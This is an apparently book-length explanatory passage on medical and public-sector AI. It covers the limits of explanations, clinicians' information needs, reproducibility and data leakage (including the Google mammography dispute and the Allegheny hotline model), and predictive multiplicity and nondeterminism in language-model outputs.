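*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, similarly found that one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not evaluate how the software had reached its overall classification.

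Checking also takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against what they might gain. In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. How much they relied on wrong advice depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money they could earn.

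The argument also seems plausible for offices and hospital wards, although a medical diagnosis, unlike a maze, often has no obviously correct answer. A reviewer with 60 cases to finish in a day has good reason to skip the explanations, and EFF has asked whether WISeR's clinicians have enough time to overrule its AI.

Some explanations contain nothing that could change the decision. Suppose a SHAP chart shows that a patient's age added 13 points to her risk. Her doctor already knows her age and has no way to judge whether 13 points is too many. A caseworker would learn more from a note that the software had counted a particular deposit as income, because she could check it against the bank statement.

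People who can't check an explanation may take its existence as a sign that the system is competent. In Xu's experiment, members of the public found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and a language model's help made them more confident in their wrong answers. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

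### What clinicians and patients say they want

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Much of the information the clinicians asked for was about the model as a whole rather than its individual outputs. They wanted to know whose records the model was trained on, so they could judge whether their own patient was similar. They also wanted performance figures that were more meaningful to them than the AUC, and specific warnings about when not to use the model. They wanted all this in their usual software, with optional further detail.

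*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), by Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, used the same interviews and found that clinicians cared more about how to act on an output than about how the model worked. AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance.

Some clinicians learned about a model by experimenting with it. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This informal counterfactual test shows how the model responds to age, but a fit 80-year-old may not respond to treatment like a typical 70-year-old.

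The interviews covered only eight clinicians, all from specialist or university hospitals, so they cannot show how common these views are. Other small studies had broadly similar results. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026) surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as factors in their trust in AI but still wanted explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high-risk, but not every time.

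Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation from physicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates highly, 118 non-experts saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of explanation that highlight parts of an image. The counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

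None of these ratings shows that people made better decisions. In the first experiment with New York flats, people who saw the simple, readable model reported more confidence in their model than people who saw the complex black box did in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. Higher trust can be harmful if it rises as much for wrong outputs as for right ones. A hospital most needs to know how often staff reject the model's mistakes, and a supplier that reports only user satisfaction leaves this out. The hospital could find out by mixing known errors into a set of old cases and asking its own staff to review them, half with explanations and half without.

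Patients and claimants usually want an explanation for other reasons, such as correcting a record or deciding whether to appeal. Experiments on diagnostic accuracy do not measure whether explanations help with these tasks, so their disappointing results are not a reason to refuse people an explanation of decisions about them. Researchers could test this by putting a mistake in each participant's file, showing participants different explanations of a refusal, and counting how many find the mistake and get the decision changed.

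## Reproducing a published result

Before a hospital buys a prediction model, or a ministry relies on one, the main evidence that it works is often an accuracy figure in a published study. Other researchers can check the figure only if they know exactly what the original team did and have the same materials. Reproducing the figure means obtaining it again from the same data and code, while replicating it means obtaining a consistent result from new data gathered to answer the same question.

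A study can be reproducible without being replicable. If a team accidentally tests a model on the same patient data used to train it, anyone who reruns the code will get the same high accuracy, but the model will do much worse on new patients.

### Three ways to repeat a study

McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, distinguish three kinds of replicability. Their "technical replicability" is what most other researchers call reproducibility.

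| Kind | What others need | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same code, data, random seeds and software versions | The published account is incomplete or contains a mistake |
| Statistical | The same method, with new random seeds or a new division into training and test sets | The original result owed something to luck |
| Conceptual | Data from other places or groups that the claim is supposed to cover | The model relied on something peculiar to the original data |

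A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as which records go into the test set. Without the original seed, another team may get slightly different results from the same code.

A technical failure is weak evidence about whether the model works, since the team may have lost a file. A statistical failure is more worrying. McDermott and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, in which published models consistently did worse when researchers divided the same collection differently. A conceptual failure matters most if the original claim was broad. A model built for one hospital's patients may be very useful there even if it fails elsewhere.

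*Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) adds measurement reproducibility, which is whether a model gives the same measurement from two scans of the same patient. This tests the finished model, and a study could pass the other three tests without anyone running this one.

### Google's breast-screening model

The best-known dispute about reproducibility in medical AI concerns a model that reads mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. In January 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney of Google Health and colleagues reported in Nature that the model could surpass human experts (*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*). Compared with human readers, it reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 points in British data. HealthDay (2020) reported that missed cancers also fell, by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The British test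 data covered almost 26,000 women at three NHS hospital groups, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020).

That October, Nature published a critique by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The Google team had not released its code, saying that the code depended too heavily on the company's internal tools and hardware, but that the written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work. The critics disagreed and listed the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) that a reader would need for each of the three neural networks combined in the model.

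| Setting | Lesion network | Breast network | Case network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Method of adjusting the parameters | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Momentum (how far earlier adjustments carry over) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Examples per adjustment | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
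| Length of training | Missing | 120,000 epochs | Missing |

The article also left out the settings for augmentation, the random changes developers make to training images to add variety. These settings can affect accuracy considerably.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested several ways Google could have been more open. It could have published the code, even if outsiders could not run all of it, with a small artificial data set to show how it worked. It could have shared the trained model, using methods that limit what others can learn from it about individual patients. If the images had to stay private, it could have released the model's predictions alongside the true outcomes, or let a few independent investigators check the analysis. The critics wrote that without such steps, the article became "a promotion of a closed technology".

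In their reply, McKinney and six colleagues made these points:

- Any researcher can apply for access to the British images, the study's largest source of data, and another group had already published results from them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share them.
- The team had now published the missing hyperparameters and more detail on augmentation.
- Most of the work built on code that Google had already made public. The rest mainly moved data around and ran jobs on Google's own computers, so it would be of little use to others.
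- Regulators would probably class the model as a medical device, and releasing it without their oversight could lead to misuse. It was also unclear who would be liable for any harm.
- Attackers might be able to extract information about patients from the model's parameters.
- Companies need to earn money from medical technology if they are to keep developing it.

The critics were right about the hyperparameters, because the team supplied them after saying the original description was sufficient. The reply is stronger on data, because researchers can get access to the British images. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) overlook this access in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, where they still use this model as an example of results that are nearly impossible to verify because the data are private.

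The argument about code is weaker. Leakage and other mistakes often occur in the code that moves and prepares data, so outsiders have good reason to read it even if they cannot run it. The reply also did not address the suggestion of releasing predictions and outcomes. These would have let a statistician recalculate the error rates, and nobody could have misused them as a medical device.

The team promised extensive testing before any clinical use. Two people who signed the reply also co-wrote *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study with several NHS trusts.

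### How leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage occurs when a model in development receives information that it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured accuracy. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example of how large this effect can be. In the example, 50 people are split evenly between two classes, such as ill and well. Each person has 5,000 measurements, all random numbers unrelated to their class. No model can do better than guessing on new people, so the true error rate is 50%.

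An analyst might proceed as follows:

1. Compare each of the 5,000 measurements with the classes of all 50 people, and keep the 100 that match best.
2. Divide the people into five groups of ten. Train a model on four groups, using only those 100 measurements, and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each group has been the test group once, then average the errors. This is called cross-validation.

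The measured error is about 3%. With 5,000 random measurements and 50 people, about 100 measurements will correlate with the classes at roughly 0.3 or more by chance. The analyst chose those 100 using data from all 50 people, including the ten in each test group, so the chance correlations appear in the test groups too.

To fix this, the analyst repeats the first step in each round, picking the best 100 measurements using only the 40 people in the training groups. Those measurements have no connection with the class of the other ten people, and the measured error returns to about 50%.

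The developers of a model used by Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline made this mistake. Since 2016, the hotline has used a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child will be removed from home within two years if staff investigate. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, report that the developers chose the model's 71 predictors using all the records and only then set aside 30% for testing.

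They made a second mistake by dividing the records at random between the training and test sets. A call about two siblings produces two records, which could end up in different sets. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the training set in effect contained many of the test set's answers. This was the main reason the accuracy figures were too high.

When the team rebuilt the model without these mistakes, its AUC was 0.74. If staff had treated the top quarter of scores as high-risk, they would have flagged 54% of the children who were later removed and 20% of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues, who had helped develop the tool, say that finding the mistakes earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used it. That may be true, but the county first adopted the model on the basis of performance figures that were too high.

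### Counting the affected studies

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing a model on the records it learned from |
| Preparing all the data together | Filling gaps in the training records with averages that include test patients |
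| Choosing predictors with the test data | The 100 best of 5,000 random measurements |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in the training and test sets |
| Predictors that give away the answer | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Training on the future | Training on claims from 2020 and testing on claims from 2018 |
| Related cases on both sides | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
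| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

They gathered 22 papers that reported such errors in 17 fields and found that leakage affected 294 studies. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. Almost a quarter of these come from a single review in law, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. A model that "predicts" a ruling from the text of the judgment, for example, uses text that does not exist until the court has decided.

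These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected studies that someone had already criticised. They consider the totals a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But their definition of leakage is broad and includes, for instance, unrepresentative test sets, which earlier researchers did not count. The totals also depend on which papers are included. An earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave a total of 329, including all 62 papers from a review of COVID-19 imaging, but the running list now includes 16 of them.

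Kapoor and Narayanan also use "reproducible" in an unusual way, requiring a correct analysis as well as available data and code. A study with leakage therefore fails even if anyone can obtain its exact numbers. In the narrower, more common sense, the example with the random measurements is reproducible.

They then checked research on civil war prediction themselves. Political scientists had begun to use complex models, such as forests of decision trees, and some reported far better results than with logistic regression. Of 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were better, and the same four had leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused data in which missing values had been filled in incorrectly,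 and one had used predictors that were stand-ins for war itself.

After correction, the complex models had no real advantage in any of the four papers. In one, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading journals. Readers could find the errors only because the researchers had shared their code, and similar errors in papers without code would have gone unnoticed.

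Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model tested on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be mediocre or excellent.

### Prediction models for COVID-19

Researchers produced hundreds of covid-19 prediction models in a short time. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed them in the BMJ, in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated as new studies appeared. By early 2021 they had assessed 232 models and rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, which means that the reported accuracy was likely to be misleading or that readers could not tell whether it was. They found only two promising enough for further testing.

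Many studies left out patients who were still ill when the study ended. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 people, of whom 50 have gone home, 10 have died and 40 are still on the ward. A model built only on the 60 who went home or died would leave out the long, difficult cases, whose outcomes doctors most want to predict.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021), Michael Roberts and colleagues found 415 relevant papers, of which only 62 passed a first check of their quality and documentation. They concluded that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. Some teams had taken their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of young children, so a model could get the right answer by telling children from adults. Others used public collections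 assembled from older ones, so they could unknowingly train and test a model on the same images.

These researchers were working in an emergency with whatever data they could find, so the failure rate is probably higher than in ordinary medical research. But their mistakes were of the same kind. DeGrave and colleagues needed the images as well as the published results to discover that such networks relied on letters and image borders.

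### How often researchers share code and data

McDermott and colleagues compared more than 100 papers on machine learning in health with papers from two other fields that use the same methods.

| Share of papers that… | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| used public data | 51% | over 90% | over 90% |
| released code | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| reported how much results varied | 38% | 17% | 33% |
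| used more than one data set | 19% | 83% | 66% |

Privacy explains much of the difference in data, but it is a poor excuse for withholding code, which normally contains no patient records. Haibe-Kains and colleagues point out that genomics researchers have shared sensitive data and complicated code for decades.

Wu and colleagues made a much larger but rougher count. They used software to search 528 papers from three conferences on AI in health and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, published from 2018 to 2024. They report that 74% of the papers used private data or did not share code. Code sharing became more common in the conference papers, but fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and that share changed little over the period.

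The software looked for the names of well-known data sets and code-sharing websites, so it could miss some data and count links to empty or unrelated pages. When the researchers read 30 of the papers themselves, they found that half had used public data, compared with the software's estimate of a third. Even so, only 23% of the 30 had shared code, so at least 77% lacked public data, shared code or both.

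Papers that used public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers that did neither. Wu and colleagues present this as a benefit of openness, but the difference may arise because well-funded teams with strong results are more willing to share their work.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues give the best recent figures for research on society and government in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, few of which would have involved machine learning, and could obtain the original data for only 24%. The rate was 69% in political science but 5% (one paper in 20) in public administration. They then tried to reproduce the results of 145 papers.

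| What the analysts had | Exactly the same result | Same or close |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Data only | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, so they rebuilt the data from the original sources | 11% | 38% |

"Close" means within 15% of the original figures. The papers in the three rows differ in other ways, and teams that share code may be more careful. Even so, the gap between the first two rows suggests that a written description of a method often leaves out choices that affect the result. This supports Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who wanted Google's code as well as a fuller description.

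Public data create another problem when researchers all use the same few datasets. In *Machine learning for myocarditis diagnosis using cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Łajczak, Sahin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies of models that detect inflammation of the heart muscle. Eight had used the same public collection of scans, and only one of the 12 had tested its model at other hospitals. The pooled AUC of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would perform at other hospitals.

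The eight studies reported totals for the collection ranging from 893 to 98,898 images, presumably because the teams had selected and prepared the scans differently. The two studies with the most images reported accuracies of 97% and over 99%, while the other six reported 89% to 91%. A reader cannot tell whether the top two had better models, easier images or leakage. Leakage can occur, for example, when a team divides a collection by image and not by patient, because pictures of the same heart can then end up in both the training and test sets.

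When patient records must stay private, Bektaş and Gönen recommend federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the updated parameters. They also suggest synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones. A team could publish synthetic records with its code so that others can run the whole analysis and look for mistakes, though they would not reproduce the published accuracy figure. Wu and colleagues warn that synthetic records often lack rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments.

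### When a model informs policy

Health systems use health technology assessment to decide whether a drug, device or test is worth paying for. The assessors' report can affect every patient in the country, so drug companies and patient groups must be able to check it. Komoda, Cardoso and colleagues reviewed research on AI tools for this work in *"Black Box Bottleneck" Paradigm and Transparency Issues* (2025). In 31 studies, about half the total, they could not tell whether the software was open source. Among the tools they could identify, 13 were open source and seven were not.

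Suppose an agency uses such a tool to sort 5,000 research abstracts on a cancer drug, and the tool wrongly discards the one trial that found serious side effects. If the agency has kept the software version, the settings and the list of abstracts, a patient group can repeat the search and find the missing trial. Otherwise the group sees only the agency's conclusion that the evidence shows no serious harm.

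In March 2020 the UK government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation whose code outsiders had not seen. A team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson wrote the rules by which simulated people infect one another at home, at work and at school, rather than using machine learning. On 16 March the team estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The model was one of the influences on the UK's decision to go into lockdown a week later.

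The code was not public at the time. Ferguson described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than 13 years earlier to study flu pandemics. In late April the team released a version that outside programmers had helped clean up. Critics soon noticed that two runs with the same settings and random seeds could give different results, and some argued that the government should disregard the model.

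In June, Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who had helped set up a service for checking scientific code, reran the simulation and got results very close to the published ones. The differences between runs were far too small to affect the conclusion that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals without strong measures.

Eglen's check could not show whether the assumptions were right. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) studied how much the assumptions affected the results. Of the simulation's 940 parameters, 19 had the most influence, and the simulation magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300%. This information could have helped the government in March 2020 by showing which facts about the virus were most urgent to measure. But Edeling's team needed the code to obtain it, and their study appeared almost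 a year after the lockdown began.

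## Different answers for the same person

Suppose a hospital reruns a research team's code with the original random seed and gets exactly the published accuracy. A different seed might have produced an equally accurate model that put one patient on the other side of the alert threshold. The research is reproducible, but that patient's result depends on a number unrelated to the patient. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Even a single language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

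### Counting the people affected

Two models can each make the right yes-or-no prediction for 900 of the same 1,000 people and still give some of those people different answers. They disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Mistakes both models make | Mistakes only the first makes | Mistakes only the second makes | People who get different predictions |
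|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are 90% accurate in every row, so an accuracy figure cannot tell a hospital which row it is in.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much predictions for the same people differ between models. Both compare a baseline model, h₀, with the Rashomon set S, which contains the models whose error rates are within a small margin of the baseline's.

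- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in S would change.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change in a single switch from the baseline to another model in S.

In symbols, for n people:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions for person i differ and 0 if they match. To calculate ambiguity, the analyst may pick a different model for each person, but to calculate discrepancy, the analyst must use the same model for everyone.

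Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four groups of 25 and four models, each wrong about a different group. Switching from any model to another changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. But all 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one other model, so the ambiguity is 100%.

They also prove that discrepancy can be at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the margin. For a baseline with a 10% error rate and no margin, the limit is 20%, as in the first row of the table. The limit on disagreement is therefore lower when the baseline is more accurate.

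### Defendants and heart patients

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight US data sets about whether defendants or released prisoners would be arrested again or miss a court date, using linear models and a margin of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On one set of 5,380 COMPAS records, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The baseline model was wrong about a third of the time, so other models could often disagree with it and still be about as accurate.

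To get the 44%, the researchers searched, for each defendant, for the most accurate linear model that reversed that defendant's prediction, and counted the defendant if the model was within the margin. Some of these defendants would get a different prediction only from a model built for that purpose, which a developer would be unlikely to produce by chance. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. Marx and colleagues regard these figures as underestimates, and they do underestimate how much an equally good model could change the predictions. But they are probably a better guide to what would have happened if another developer had built the model in the usual way.

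Ambiguity also differed by race. On a second COMPAS data set, about violent offences, it was 72.9% for African American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

Many of these people are close to the borderline, where a small change in score reverses the prediction. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) gives this as the reason for its own high figures, such as an ambiguity of 38% on COMPAS data across 100 models with similar performance.

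In medicine, the largest study concerns QRISK, which doctors in England use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. English guidelines recommend offering statins at a risk of 10% or more. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* used the records of 3.8 million patients to build several versions of the model. Of the women with an estimated risk of 9% to 10% in the first version, 95% had an estimated risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Yet the versions were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, with scores of 0.86 to 0.87 on a measure similar to the AUC.

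The most important difference between the versions was whether they allowed for the decline in cardiovascular disease, about 4% a year. That is a fall of about a third over a decade, so a model that ignores it will tend to overestimate the risk of recent patients. This error barely affects measures of how well a model ranks patients, because their order stays much the same. Comparing predicted risks with the number of people who actually fell ill would give a hospital a reason to prefer one version.

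A 2020 study compared 19 statistical and machine learning models for the same disease. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, patients with a risk of about 10% on a conventional calculator had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% in a neural network. In BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020), the researchers warn that a patient's treatment could depend on an arbitrary choice of technique. They also warn against models that ignore censoring, which occurs when patients leave the records before the ten-year prediction period ends. A model that counts those patients as healthy will underestimate risk, but this error can be corrected.

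### Fifty networks that differ by chance

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of chance by training four types of neural network on each of five collections of medical images, 50 times per combination. The 50 training runs for each combination differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer.

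The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound scans. The ultrasound collection had only 546 training images and 156 test images. An image counted even if just one of the 50 networks gave a different answer, so the 50% figure does not mean that the networks were evenly split on half the images.

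Accuracy was a poor guide to which network to use. Networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images. By the study's main statistical test, only two of the 1,000 networks were distinguishable from the best in their group. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that this test is conservative, and they found many more differences with another test that compares two networks image by image. For one type of network on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the others were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. The choice of network was therefore sometimes less arbitrary than the main result suggests.

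A more complex model does not always give more consistent answers. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that such a model can be more accurate and yet produce more disagreement, because its boundary between "yes" and "no" is more intricate and shifts more easily with small changes in training. Lockfisch and colleagues found otherwise when they compared a small network with a larger one of the same family. On breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed, but some X-rays moved from stable to unstable and others moved the opposite way, so a hospital that upgraded would have changed which patients received unreliable results.

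*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a mathematical result showing that some multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, so developers cannot eliminate it entirely.

### Alike on the test, different in use

Training several models and comparing their predictions on the test set can reveal multiplicity, but models that agree on the test set can still give different predictions in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed. The networks performed about equally well on the ordinary test set, but their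 performance varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

The pneumonia network that relied on the word "portable" shows how this can happen. Suppose a second network, trained on the same X-rays, relied on the lungs instead and was just as accurate on the same test. Only the second would still work at a hospital whose machines do not print the word. Both networks would have met the developer's training goal, which was to classify the training images correctly. To choose the second one deliberately, the developer would have to test what each network relies on, for example by covering the word.

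Models can even make identical predictions using different factors. Black and colleagues describe two credit-scoring models that agreed on every case in the data, although one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. The explanation a refused applicant receives may therefore depend on which model the lender trained, even if both models would refuse the application.

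### Why a language model's answer varies

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z. The software converts the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

and picks a token at random according to them. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model is about to rate a patient, and the only candidates are "urgent" with a score of 2 and "routine" with a score of 1.

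| Temperature | Probability of "urgent" | Probability of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At zero the formula no longer works, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Small differences between runs add up across an organisation. If a model rates a particular patient as urgent 90% of the time, two nurses who each ask once will get different answers 18% of the time. If ten nurses ask, they will all get the same answer only 35% of the time.

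Most commercial services still give varying answers when the temperature is set to zero, although that setting should prevent this. This is partly because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

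Thinking Machines found in 2025 that the order of the additions varies mainly because the load on the server changes, as Willison (2025) reports. Many engineers had assumed that it varied because a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. A provider processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up and orders the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the resulting tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. A patient's summary could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

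Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. It then rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this takes about 34% more computing time. Two summaries with different wording can still lead a caseworker to the same conclusion, so an agency should count how often the conclusion changes.

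The fix makes a run repeatable, but a model may still change its answer when someone only rewords the question, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study by Bolla and colleagues. A claimant's result could therefore depend on how she phrased her letter.

The version changes that Abraham and Bucknall documented are a separate problem. Random variation affects some people on any given day, whereas a new version can change the treatment of everyone who applies after a certain date. An agency could detect such a change by rerunning the same 200 old cases every week. If two runs on the same day normally disagree on 3% of the cases, and this week's answers differ from last month's on 12%, the provider has probably changed something.

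### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong to the person?

Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity takes away the usual justification for a model's decisions, which is that the developer chose the most accurate model. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An equally accurate model would have treated this person better.
2. The developer had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.
3. A body needs a good reason to subject someone to a harmful decision when an equally good alternative would have spared them.
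4. Therefore the decision is unjustified.

If the first premise requires only that a model better for the applicant could exist, nobody could ever justify a refusal. Black and colleagues accept that, in theory, such a model exists for every individual. A developer could take the most accurate model and add an exception for one applicant, making at most one extra mistake. The premise is much stronger when an ordinary change, such as a new random seed, would have reversed the result.

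The second premise is often true, but developers can make it false. Black and colleagues propose that developers write down in advance what else a model must do besides being accurate, and why. In their loan example, the model must be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have similar rates of correct approval across demographic groups. Such requirements narrow the choice but don't always leave a single model. When Marx and colleagues chose among COMPAS models by how evenly accurate they were across racial groups, 102 models were still nearly tied.

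The third premise is the most disputed. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject it as a general principle. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they settle on defining an arbitrary decision as one that does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. A bank that uses a poor model and turns away a reliable borrower loses money, but they see no reason why it should owe the borrower a duty to pursue its profits efficiently. They make exceptions for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate, and for organisations that have promised to use certain criteria.

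Creel and Hellman worry about people being refused everywhere. If one bank's model has an odd fault, the borrower can go to another bank. If every bank uses the same model, or trains its own on the same data, they may all refuse the same person. On this view, disagreement between models is useful because it gives people a second chance. Black and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but reply that US credit laws are meant to prevent arbitrary decisions by each lender, whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus.

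Creel and Hellman's reasoning about private lenders offers little reassurance when the decision-maker is a public agency, because a claimant cannot take her case to a rival benefits office. A fault in a single national model can therefore exclude her completely. Black and colleagues add that governments have a special legal duty to be consistent. In medicine, Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and cannot give properly informed consent to a decision that varies unpredictably between equally valid models.

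The objection to arbitrariness matters most when the law does not determine a right answer, as when an agency decides whose claim to investigate. But if a claimant meets the legal conditions for a benefit, refusing it wrongs her whether the refusal resulted from a random seed or a published rule.

People vary too. Two doctors may disagree about one X-ray, and a defendant's sentence may depend on which judge is sitting that day. This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from a model. If two caseworkers disagree on 15% of claims and two equally good models disagree on 8%, replacing the caseworkers with a model would make decisions less arbitrary. But institutions use guidelines, second opinions and appeals to limit human inconsistency, and a model that replaces the caseworkers may also remove the chance that another caseworker would see the case differently.

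### Voting, abstaining and drawing lots

An agency can train many models and use the majority's prediction. Black and colleagues recommend this for governments because the majority vote disagrees less with the individual models, on average, than any other predictor. Majority voting also works across repeated runs of one language model. Suppose a model finds a claimant eligible in 70% of runs. Two single runs would disagree 42% of the time, but two majority votes of 11 runs each would disagree only about 14% of the time. Each vote takes 11 times as much computing as a single run, and if the more common answer is wrong, voting produces it more often.

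Another approach is to withhold the prediction when the models disagree, and to refer the case to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten networks that had to be unanimous. In most of their tests, the remaining predictions were more accurate and more stable. But every network made the same mistake on some chest X-rays, so requiring unanimity did not catch those mistakes.

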